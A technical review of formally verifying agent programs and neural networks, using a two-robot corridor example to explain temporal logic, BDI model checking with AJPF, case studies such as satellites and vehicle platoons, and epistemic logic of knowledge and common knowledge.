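# Verifying agent-based systems and neural networks: the frameworks and their limits for safety assurance

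## Agents, neural networks and what it means to verify them

In computer science, an agent is a computational entity that perceives an environment and chooses its own actions. A neural network is a numerical function whose behaviour comes from training on data. Verifying either one means showing that it, or a model of it, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of its required behaviour. Neural network verification is the younger field, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still describes it as an open problem after seven annual contests between the tools. The two fields increasingly overlap because engineers now build agents out of neural networks.

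For example, two delivery robots might approach a one-lane corridor from opposite ends. They must never both be inside it, and each must eventually get through. Each robot might be controlled by a few dozen hand-written rules, a neural network that reads camera images, or a language model that exchanges messages with the other robot. The requirements are the same in every case, but an engineer asked to prove that the robots meet them has something different to work from.

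### What the engineer writes down

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) reserves the term "rational agent" for an agent with explicit reasons for its choices. The predominant design is the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In a BDI programming language, the engineer writes the beliefs, goals and plans. For example, a robot's plan might be to enter a corridor if its goal is to reach the far end and it believes the corridor is empty. A reviewer can find this rule in the code and object to it if it is a bad one.

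A neural network has no such line. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines a network as a graph of operations on real numbers that computes a function from vectors to vectors, f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ. In the book's smallest example, one node computes 2x + 1 and the next computes max(0, x), so f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). The max operation is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. Practical networks have many such nodes arranged in layers, and training sets the constants (here the 2 and the 1). The engineer chooses the graph's shape, or architecture, and supplies the data and a training objective, which is a score that training tries to improve. If the resulting robot follows a rule about empty corridors, that rule is spread across all the constants.

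This limits what anyone can specify, as well as what they can read. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and always gives the right answer. He had a mathematical definition of "factorial" to compare it with. Nobody has a comparable definition of recognising a cat, or of "the corridor is occupied" in terms of pixels, and as Albarghouthi points out, the absence of a definition is the reason for using deep learning in the first place. Full correctness is therefore out of reach for such tasks, but engineers can still state single properties. These usually take the form of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output:

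for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

For the toy network above, one such property is that inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 1 and 3, which a line of arithmetic confirms. A more serious example is ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an aircraft controller that takes five measurements relating an aircraft to an intruder and outputs one of five advisories. The software's designers wrote nine properties for it. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing.

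An LLM agent is a large language model, a neural network that generates text, inside a software loop that lets it call tools, keep memory and exchange messages. The conventional code around the model, called the orchestration layer, routes messages, grants access to tools and sets the order of steps. The engineer writes this code and the prompts, usually for a model that someone else trained. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with older systems by what happens when a user supplies a new fact. A classic knowledge base keeps the fact available for later reasoning, whereas a language model can use it while it remains in the prompt, but the weights that hold the model's knowledge do not change. An instruction such as "Give way to the other robot" in a prompt is an input to a numerical function, even though it looks like a rule in a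 BDI program.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses "agent" only for systems that adapt their decisions instead of following a set plan. This would exclude some programs that use a language model, such as a script that sends each incoming email to a model for a summary.

Several agents acting in a shared environment form a multi-agent system, whose joint behaviour depends on all of them. Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, recalls that the field began with the idea of a team of experts cooperating on a problem too hard for any one of them, and later widened to cover everything that arises when AI systems interact. Some of the field's veterans complain that builders of LLM systems use its name without its substance. Definitions usually include the condition that no single agent has a view of the whole system,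 as in *MALBO* (2025). The corridor robots are a multi-agent system even if they never exchange a message, because each one's progress depends on what the other does.

"Agent" describes a role and "neural network" describes an implementation, so a system can be either or both. A network that sorts photographs is not an agent, and a BDI program can be an agent without containing a network. The ACAS Xu network becomes the decision-making part of an agent when its advice is used to steer an aircraft. An agent that uses a trained network to choose its actions is a neural agent, and it has the verification problems of both agents and neural networks.

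### The dispute over the word "agent"

The definition of an agent as something that perceives and acts is broad, and close to the one in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, found no consensus in the literature and note that some formal definitions include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They see words like "belief" and "goal" as interpretations placed on mathematical operations. Surveys of commercial products avoid the problem of breadth by setting a threshold. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) requires that a system do most of its task independently, break high-level objectives into subgoals, and change its environment directly through tools, criteria that exclude thermostats.

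Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no such list can settle the matter by itself. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition presupposes a choice by the observer. For example, an observer can credit a broken thermostat stuck at 20° with the goal of setting the room to 20°. Research on inferring goals from behaviour has a more exact version of this problem, in which a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. An observer can also draw the boundary of an agent that runs on a neural network in different places, counting every layer and the random-number generator as part of the agent, or only the last few layers.

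Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. The argument's weakest step is probably the one from "depends on a choice" to "depends on an arbitrary choice", because some boundaries and goals predict a system's behaviour much better than others. The paper itself suggests choosing between frames by their predictive power.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject the idea that agency is a property of individuals. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, and that how they do so is linked to who is held responsible for what happens. They worry that a company that calls its product an agent can more easily shift blame onto it.

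Verification does not require settling any of these questions, but someone must still decide where to draw the boundary between the robot and its environment before writing any formulas. If the camera is treated as part of the environment, a proof about the robot's decisions does not cover errors caused by a dirty lens.

### States, transitions and two formulas

The corridor is typically modelled as a transition system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation giving the states each action can lead to, one or more initial states, and labels recording which basic statements are true in each state. Each robot has three states (waiting, inside and passed) and two actions (entering and leaving). Composing the two robots gives 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, and if they share no actions, only one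 robot moves at each step. A run is a sequence of joint states that begins in an initial state and follows the transitions.

Temporal logic is a language for properties of such runs. Its two most useful operators are □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). The formula □p is true of a run if p holds in every state of it, and ◇p is true if p holds in at least one. Either operator can define the other, since "always p" means the same as "never not p", or □p = ¬◇¬p. A system satisfies a formula when all its runs do. Write in₁ for "robot 1 is inside" and passed₁ for "robot 1 has passed", and likewise for robot 2. The corridor's requirements then become:

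□¬(in₁ ∧ in₂)

◇passed₁ ∧ ◇passed₂

The formula with □ is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so at an identifiable moment. The formula with ◇ is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite wait violates it, because the robot might still pass later. For robots that shuttle back and forth all day, the natural liveness property is a response formula, □(waiting₁ → ◇passed₁), with a matching formula for robot 2.

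Engineers need both kinds. Two robots that stand still for ever have a perfect safety record.

### Model checking the corridor

A model checker searches all reachable states of a model for a violation. It either reports that every run satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, which is a run that does not. With no rule about entering, the search quickly finds a counterexample in which robot 1 enters, then robot 2 enters, making the safety formula false. If the engineer adds a rule that a robot enters only when the corridor is empty, the state with both robots inside becomes unreachable, the other eight remain, and the safety formula holds.

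That result depends on treating "look and enter" as one indivisible step. If the model splits it into two steps, the checker finds a new counterexample in which both robots see an empty corridor before either enters, and then both go in. The robots follow the same rule in both models. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that provable guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. Dennis and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to search all executions of the real program. This removes a layer of modelling, but it is typically much slower, and the program's surroundings still need a model.

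Liveness requires additional assumptions. In the eight-state model, both robots get through the corridor, provided that the system keeps moving while any move is possible. If a third robot that circles another floor forever is added, the enlarged model has an infinite run in which only that robot moves. The liveness formula then fails, although nothing near the corridor has changed. *Reactive Temporal Logic* (van Glabbeek, 2020) illustrates the problem with two bars. Bart, the only customer in a London bar, is certain to get his one beer until the same model also includes two customers in Tokyo who never stop drinking. The usual convention counts every infinite run as possible, including runs in which nothing happens in London. To rule these out, the engineer must add an assumption, for instance that a robot which stays able to move eventually does. This assumption is reasonable, but it is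 false if a robot's battery runs out in the corridor.

The other difficulty is size. Ten three-state robots have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and twenty have up to about 3.5 billion. The possible inputs to a network that takes real values cannot be listed at all, so verifiers analyze whole regions of input. Bound propagation, for example, pushes ranges of values through the layers. In the basic case, these verifiers prove properties of a single decision, whereas properties written with □ and ◇ cover whole runs. For example, proving a property of the form "if P(x) then Q(f(x))" could guarantee that a robot never outputs "enter" when its range-finder readings show the corridor occupied.

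### What a verdict is worth

A sound verifier never calls an unsafe system safe, and a complete one always reaches an answer, given enough time. Definitions of soundness vary slightly. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) allows a sound verifier to raise false alarms, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every counterexample to be genuine. Many practical tools give up completeness and sometimes answer "unknown". The scoring at VNN-COMP 2026 shows that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. Testing is not sound in this sense, because a system can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

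Even a sound "yes" applies only to the specification someone wrote. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal distinction: verification addresses the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation addresses "Am I building the right product?" If the corridor robots satisfy both formulas but wait their turn in front of a fire exit, verification has succeeded but validation has failed. Validation also has to catch faulty models, such as the one that treated looking and entering as a single step.

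Assurance is the wider aim of justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that formal proof may be impossible for many complex systems, in which case engineers have to verify a simplified model, test, or run many simulated trials. An assurance argument can draw on all of these, and it has to explain why together they justify confidence that the system is safe enough.

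Proofs about BDI programs, neural networks and groups of agents can look similar but justify very different levels of confidence. They can differ in what the engineers specify (a whole run, a single decision or an agent's beliefs) and in what they check (the running program, the trained weights or a model of either). They can also differ in what they assume about sensors, timing and other agents, and in how many states, layers or robots the method can handle.

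## Agent programs whose beliefs and goals can be checked

A BDI program stores its beliefs and goals as separate, named items, so an engineer can write specifications that mention them. For example, an engineer can specify that the robot never enters the corridor unless it believes the corridor is empty. Someone watching the robot from outside could not check this. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls such properties cognitive, because checking them requires access to an agent's knowledge and reasoning. An engineer needs only inputs and outputs to check a behavioural property.

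### Agent programming languages

Yoav Shoham proposed agent-oriented programming in the early 1990s. He wanted programs made of agents that act on their own, unlike the objects in object-oriented programming, which do nothing until other code calls them. The programmer describes an agent's state in terms such as beliefs and commitments. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) languages also draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) traces these languages back to the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987.

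Anand Rao later simplified this design into AgentSpeak, an abstract language with exact rules for choosing and executing plans. Jason is a practical version that runs in Java. GOAL defines an agent's possible actions as capabilities, each with explicit conditions that must hold before the action and others that should hold after it. Most of the studies below use Gwendolen, a language designed for verification.

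A corridor robot in Gwendolen could have these two plans:

```
+!far_end [achieve] : {B corridor_empty}  <- perf(enter), *far_end;
+!far_end [achieve] : {~B corridor_empty} <- *corridor_empty;
```

The symbol `+!` marks that the robot has adopted a goal, here reaching the far end. The braces hold the guard, a condition on the agent's beliefs, with `B` for "believes" and `~B` for "does not believe". The steps after the arrow are the plan's body. In the first plan the robot enters, then waits (`*`) until it believes it is at the far end. In the second it waits until it believes the corridor is empty. "Achieve" means that the robot keeps trying plans for this goal until it believes it has succeeded.

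If the sensor stops sending readings, the robot has no belief that the corridor is empty, so it waits. If the guard in the first plan were `~B corridor_occupied` instead, the robot would enter, because it would have no belief that the corridor is occupied either.

### One reasoning cycle

An interpreter runs such a program by repeating a reasoning cycle. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, give a version that does not depend on any one language. In outline:

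1. The agent reads its percepts, which are symbols such as `corridor_empty` that other software derives from the sensors.
2. It adds new percepts to its beliefs, drops beliefs that it no longer perceives to be true, and records each change as an event.
3. It selects an event and looks for plans whose trigger matches the event and whose guard is true. If several qualify, it selects one.
4. It adds the plan to its intentions, each of which is a stack of partly executed plans.
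5. It selects an intention and carries out the next step.

Suppose robot 1 is waiting under the second plan when robot 2 leaves the corridor. Robot 1 gains the belief `corridor_empty` and stops waiting. The second plan has no more steps, but the robot does not yet believe it is at the far end, so the interpreter looks for a plan again. This time the first plan's guard is true, so the robot's next step is to enter the corridor.

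The interpreter tests the guard when it selects the plan, but the robot may enter some cycles later, after carrying out steps from other intentions. The safety formula failed in the corridor model because of this same gap between checking and entering. Gwendolen lets a programmer lock an intention so that no other intention interrupts it. This shortens the gap, but the other robot can still move during it.

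### How AJPF explores every run

Java Pathfinder is a model checker for Java programs, built as a modified Java virtual machine. It records each point at which an execution could have gone differently, then goes back and tries the alternatives. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adds support for BDI agents. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can run it on the robot's own code without a separate model of the agent, an approach called program model checking.

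The engineer writes a small program, called a verification environment, to stand in for the corridor, because the corridor itself is not a Java program. In the satellite study described below, the verification environment draws a new set of percepts at random each time the agent acts. AJPF follows every possible outcome of each draw, so ten independent yes-or-no percepts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches at each action.

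AJPF converts the property into an automaton and explores it in step with the program. The property language has five basic statements about an agent *ag* and a simple fact *f*, and Dennis and colleagues define them as follows:

- **B**ₐg f (belief) is true if f follows from the agent's beliefs under the programming language's own rules of inference.
- **G**ₐg f (goal) is true if f is in the agent's set of goals.
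- **I**ₐg f (intention) is true if f is in that set and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it.
- **A**ₐg f (action) is true if the last action to change the environment was f, and *ag* took it.
- **P**(f) (percept) is true if f is a percept that holds in the environment.

Engineers combine these with "not", "or" and two temporal operators, "until" and "release", from which □ and ◇ can be derived. For example, a rescue robot's specification might be that if it believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them:

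**B** found → ◇(**B** free ∨ **I** free)

Apart from inference over beliefs, checking these definitions only requires looking things up in the interpreter's data structures. A belief need not be true, unlike knowledge in the logics of the next section. The fact f must be a single concrete statement, so the language cannot express a belief about another agent's belief, or even a belief that something is *not* the case.

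### From facts to beliefs

The usual safety property is □¬bad: nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues propose checking a different formula:

□**B**¬bad

Similarly, the liveness property ◇good becomes ◇**B** good. The argument starts from the machine's design. Engineers often separate an autonomous system's high-level decisions from its continuous control, such as steering and thrust. Control engineers already have mathematical methods for continuous control, but the agent, which often takes over from a human pilot or operator, needs a new method.

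The next premise is that nobody can exhaustively verify such a system together with the real world. Any model of the system's environment rests on assumptions, and a proof that the system avoids some outcome depends on all of them. These assumptions may be deep in the model's code, where even its programmers can overlook them.

The world affects an agent's choices only through percepts and messages, which an engineer can list by reading the program. If AJPF explores every combination of these inputs, the result holds however the world behaves. A BDI program also records what the agent believed when it acted, so AJPF can compare each choice with those beliefs. Engineers can therefore prove, without modelling the world in detail, that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They can then add assumptions about sensors and motors as explicit formulas and derive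 what will actually happen.

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □**B**¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. This is a stronger condition, because an agent with no opinion would satisfy only the paraphrase. AJPF cannot check the formula as written because of the restriction on negated beliefs, so in practice the engineer chooses a positive statement such as "safe" and requires the agent to believe it when taking a risky action.

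### A corridor robot with a faulty sensor

If robot 1's range finder jams and reports an empty corridor while robot 2 is inside, robot 1 believes the report, the guard is true, and it drives in. This makes the formula □¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) false. But robot 1 did nothing it believed to be unsafe, and if it infers "safe" from the same range finder, the belief version of the property remains true throughout the crash.

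AJPF would have explored this run, since one possible series of draws has `corridor_empty` arriving every time. It would have reported no violation, because the verification environment contains a percept about robot 2 and no robot 2. To reach a conclusion about the real corridor, the engineer has to add an assumption about the sensor:

□(**B**₁ corridor_empty → ¬in₂)

Robot 1 therefore never selects the plan to enter while robot 2 is inside. The jammed range finder makes the assumption false, so the proof does not cover the crash, and an investigator can see which assumption failed. Even with a perfect sensor, robot 2 could enter after robot 1 looks but before robot 1 goes in.

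Random percepts are more useful for checking how an agent handles a sensor that flickers between "empty" and "not empty". AJPF tries every sequence of the two reports, including ones that no tester would think of, so it finds plans that work only when the reports arrive in a sensible order.

Dennis and colleagues concede that their guarantees cover the robot's decisions and not external effects, so a verified robot could still hit someone in the corridor if its beliefs were wrong. They reply that a proof about effects would also depend on assumptions, and that their method makes those assumptions explicit. The method can also establish whether software that replaces an operator would make the same decisions as a person with the same instruments.

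This is a good defence of dividing the work, but somebody else still has to show that the sensors are right. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robots that run generated programs, also notes that even a verified program can be dangerous if the robot misreads its surroundings or its actions have different effects from those in the model.

### Rescue robots, satellites and cruise control

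Dennis and colleagues tried the method on three systems. In the simplest, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. They used AJPF to show that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also showed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

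To prove that the robot will really find the person, the researchers added three assumptions: the sensors are accurate, the robot is where it believes it is, and the person stays still. An automated logic prover then derived the result. If the person can move, the proof fails because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. For a system with a second robot that lifts rubble, the researchers checked each robot's program separately and combined the results by assuming that messages arrive. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which a later section discusses further.

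The satellite study is a better test, because the team wrote the code to fly satellites in formation, without planning to verify it. Each satellite had thrusters on three axes, with a spare fuel line for each. The developers had already run the software on physical test models and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures. Model checking still exposed gaps. For example, the agent needed extra plans for when a thruster is reported broken after the satellite has already aborted its manoeuvre, and for when a repaired thruster is reported broken again.

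The table gives results from a laptop with 8 GB of memory. All the properties assume some cooperation from the environment, for example that the satellite receives a flight plan when it requests one or that the other satellites respond.

| Agent | What it eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no failures | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, repairable failures in one thruster | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
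| One satellite, failures in any of three thrusters | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Follower in a group | It has told the leader that it is in position | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| Leader of four satellites | The group has formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader, changing formation | The group has formed a line, after forming a square | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

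These state spaces are tiny by the standards of model checking, yet the times are long. The times do not closely follow the state counts, because some states require much more logical inference than others. The second row includes failures in only one thruster because the researchers could not build the automaton for all three in reasonable time. "Whatever information arrives" therefore covered only inputs from a list short enough to check. The researchers also assumed, for simplicity, that reasoning takes no time, so the environment changed its percepts only when the agent acted.

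In the cruise-control study, someone else had already done the work that the method leaves out. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with continuous motion, to prove that cars avoid collisions if they obey certain limits on acceleration and lane changes. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also pursued goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and followed the British rule of returning to the left lane. They then used AJPF to prove

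□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

and similar formulas for changing lane to the left and right. So the extra goals do not lead the agent to break the limits in the collision proof, provided that the software computes "safe" correctly. The paper gives no state counts or run times for this study or for the rescue robots.

### Vehicle platoons

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) verified Gwendolen code for joining and leaving a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a human-driven leader under automatic control. To join, a vehicle asks the leader, waits while another vehicle opens a gap of about 17 metres, and changes lane only after the leader agrees. Its automatic steering starts when it is within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead.

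These manoeuvres have time limits, which AJPF cannot express, and the whole platoon was too large for it to check, so the team split the requirements between two tools. AJPF checked a single vehicle's code, with percepts and messages arriving in any order. Uppaal, a model checker for automata with clocks, checked a leader and three other vehicles, with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. A short theorem justifies combining the results as long as no requirement mixes the two kinds of property, as "Within five seconds the vehicle believes it has permission" does.

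AJPF took around 12 hours and Uppaal less than 3 seconds, but Uppaal did not have to execute any agent code. Uppaal's results included bounds on how long manoeuvres take, such as 50 to 90 seconds for joining. AJPF verified, among other properties, that a vehicle which never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane. This property does not cover a vehicle that receives an agreement, loses it and changes lane anyway. Kamali and colleagues also give a more general version, using the operator "unless", that is closer to the actual requirement.

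The agent lacked two procedures for communication delays: one to keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay, and one to dissolve the platoon if the delay does not pass. When the team added them, AJPF could no longer verify any property. Although only two procedures were left out, the omission matters because they handle emergencies. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) later added reasoning about the road space each vehicle occupies or is about to claim.

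### Verified agents as safety monitors and executives

Recent designs give the verified agent a smaller job. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a robot for inspecting nuclear sites in which ordinary, unverified software does the navigation and a Gwendolen agent can override it. ROS is the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting a robot's software components. The agent has a single plan: when it receives the percept `too_close`, meaning that an obstacle is within 5 cm, it sends a stop command and adds the belief `stopped`. AJPF verified the property

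□(**B** too_close → ◇**B** stopped)

This does not prove that the wheels stop, because the plan adds the belief `stopped` straight after sending the command, even if the wheels keep turning. The original requirement was to stop immediately, but the formula replaces this with "eventually" because AJPF has no explicit timing. The paper prints part of the verification environment, and that part generates only the percept `stopped`. Unless the full version also generates `too_close`, the formula is true only because its condition never arises.

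Besides this proof, Benjumea and colleagues modelled the component that passes on speed commands in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that after a stop request it outputs only zero speed. In the laboratory they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. They acknowledge that a stationary robot may still be in a dangerous place, and that the agent shares a laser scanner with the navigation software it is supposed to check. A fault in that scanner could make both wrong at once, as in the corridor.

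*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the BDI agent a larger role. The agent makes all the executive decisions, such as choosing the next waypoint, while neural networks handle only narrower tasks such as classifying images. The agent and a component called the Explainer receive all the system's information. If an inspector asks why the robot cannot go to a certain waypoint, the Explainer has the agent try the instruction without moving the robot and reports which condition blocked it. This would let inspectors probe safety rules without reading temporal logic. The paper is a proposal, and the system had not yet been built.

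### What the method costs

Programmers usually write every plan in advance. Stringer and colleagues propose a robot that notices when one of its actions keeps failing and replaces it. A Mars rover, for instance, could find another route. They start by assuming that changed plans need verifying again, although they hope to identify cases where this is unnecessary. If a check takes hours, the rover may have to wait that long before using its new plan. An alternative is to generate plans from a formal specification, as in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), which uses a logic that the next section explains.

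Even when plans are written by hand, the code may not state the reasons for them. Most BDI languages allow plans that respond to an event without serving any stated goal, and Bordini and colleagues point out that the purpose of such a plan exists only in the designer's mind. The Safe-ROS agent, for example, has one plan, which responds to a percept, and its program contains no goal of avoiding collisions. Bordini and colleagues extend two BDI languages so that every plan, including its reactions to events, belongs to an explicit goal.

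Checking can also be slow, and the number of states grows quickly. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which the model checker SPIN took 65 seconds to verify a property and AJPF took 9 hours. Yang and Holvoet translate programs in vGOAL, a language based on GOAL, into models for faster checkers, and prove that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Their model of three warehouse robots still grew from 1,799 states to 45,743 when each robot had three deliveries instead of one. Building the larger model took nearly seven hours, and checking two properties then took about 24 minutes with the faster of their two checkers. They also propose a shortcut that tests combinations of single deliveries. Any error it finds is real, but finding none does not prove the full program correct.

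In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that an agent's rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but that the proof methods scale less well. He advised keeping the agent as small as possible, an approach that Safe-ROS takes to the extreme.

The remaining difficulty is turning sensor data into symbols. The satellites had an "abstraction engine" that could turn a fuel pressure of 65.3 into a statement about whether a thruster was broken, and the verification began with that statement. Probabilities are one way to allow for mistakes at this stage. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) compile an agent program and a description of its environment into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM can then calculate how likely a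 property is to hold. The result depends on the error rates the engineer supplies for sensors and actions.

How hard those rates are to justify depends on the sensor. Safe-ROS turns data into a symbol by comparing the shortest laser reading with 0.05 metres, which a reviewer can check at a glance. A corridor robot with a camera would probably need a neural network to produce `corridor_empty`, and AJPF would not check whether the network's output was correct.

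## What agents know and what they can bring about

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge. Knowledge is a stricter condition than the belief used in Gwendolen programs, because an agent can know only what is true. The robot with the jammed range finder believed that the corridor was empty, but it did not know this, because the belief was false. Epistemic logic can also express what agents know about one another and what they know as a group, which AJPF's belief operator cannot. An engineer can use it to work out what information the robots need in order to share the corridor, before programming either one.

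### Interpreted systems

The usual model for this purpose is the interpreted system, which *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* credits to Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. Each agent has a local state, which contains the information it can use to choose its next action. The environment has a state of its own for everything else, such as messages still on their way. A global state is a snapshot of all of these together:

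(lₑ, l₁, …, lₙ)

A run gives the global state at each moment, and the system is the set of all possible runs. The engineer also records which basic facts are true at each moment of each run.

An agent cannot distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. Agent i knows φ, written Kᵢφ, if φ holds in every global state of the system that i cannot distinguish from the actual one.

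In the eight-state corridor model, a robot enters only when the corridor is empty. If each robot's local state records only whether it is waiting, inside or past the corridor, three global states look the same to robot 1 while it waits. Robot 2 is inside in one of them, so robot 1 does not know that the corridor is empty. Robot 1 knows that robot 2 is not inside only in the two states where robot 1 is already inside itself.

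The model has a gap because the robots follow a rule about an empty corridor but cannot tell from their local states when it is empty. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves that no robot could follow such a rule. Suppose that an agent's local state determines whether it takes an action, and that φ is true whenever it does. Then the agent knows φ whenever it acts. Otherwise, there would be another possible state in which the agent had the same local state but φ was false. It would act there too, so φ would not always be true when it acted.

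The theorem applies to both rule-based and neural robots, and to machines that nobody would describe as thinking. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money. When it loses contact with the bank, it has to turn away even a rich customer, because it does not know that she has enough money.

The engineer therefore has to add a sensor reading to each robot's local state. If the sensor is right in every run, a robot that reads "clear" knows that the corridor is clear. But if the sensor jams on "clear" while robot 2 is inside in even one possible run, that reading never gives robot 1 knowledge, even in runs where the sensor works. Moses makes the same point about a bedside lamp. A switch in the "on" position can be said to know that the lamp is lit only if no possible run includes a burnt-out bulb. What an agent knows depends on which runs the engineer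 counts as possible, just as the proofs about beliefs in the previous section depended on an assumption about the sensor.

### What a group knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, extend the definition to a group G:

- D_G φ (distributed knowledge): φ holds in every global state that no member of G can tell apart from the actual one. Someone who knew everything the members know would know φ.
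- E_G φ: every member of G knows φ.
- C_G φ (common knowledge): everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

Deadlock is an example of distributed knowledge. Suppose robot 1 knows that it is waiting for robot 2, and robot 2 knows that it is waiting for robot 1. Neither knows that they are both stuck, but this follows from the two facts together. If either robot tells the other what it is waiting for, the other will know that they are deadlocked.

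The difference between "everyone knows" and common knowledge is easier to miss. Halpern and Moses illustrate it with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. If their father keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, both will always answer "no". But if he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both will answer "no" the first time he asks and "yes" the second.

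Both children already knew before the announcement that at least one of them had a muddy forehead. But Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know that anyone was muddy. After the announcement, she knew that Bob knew someone was muddy. When he did not answer "yes" at once, she could conclude that he saw mud on her. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked out that their own forehead was muddy.

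### Agreeing who goes first over a bad radio

Suppose that robot 1's battery is low, so it decides to go first and tells robot 2 by radio. Messages are truthful, but any of them may be lost without warning. If the message arrives, robot 2 knows who is going first, but robot 1 does not know that robot 2 knows. Robot 2 can send an acknowledgement, but then it does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each message adds at most one level of knowledge, and whichever robot sent the last one does not know whether it arrived.

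Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages solves this problem. If the last message delivered in a run had not arrived, its sender would have seen exactly the same things, so the sender cannot tell the two runs apart. If a fact is common knowledge in the original run, the sender knows that it is, so the fact must also be common knowledge in the run without that message. Repeating this argument for each earlier message shows that a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. Without messages, robot 2 knows nothing about robot 1's battery, so the robots never have common knowledge of who goes first.

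In the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in the 1970s, two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger who may be captured. Any protocol that guarantees neither general attacks alone also prevents them from ever attacking. Halpern and Moses add that this is true even if the protocol only has to guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. The generals can still attack together with high probability if messages are likely enough to arrive.

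The theorem still allows common knowledge that does not depend on messages. The manufacturer can install the rule "eastbound robots go first" in both robots, which makes it common knowledge because it holds in every possible run. If the robots share an accurate clock, the time is common knowledge too, so eastbound robots could go during even-numbered minutes.

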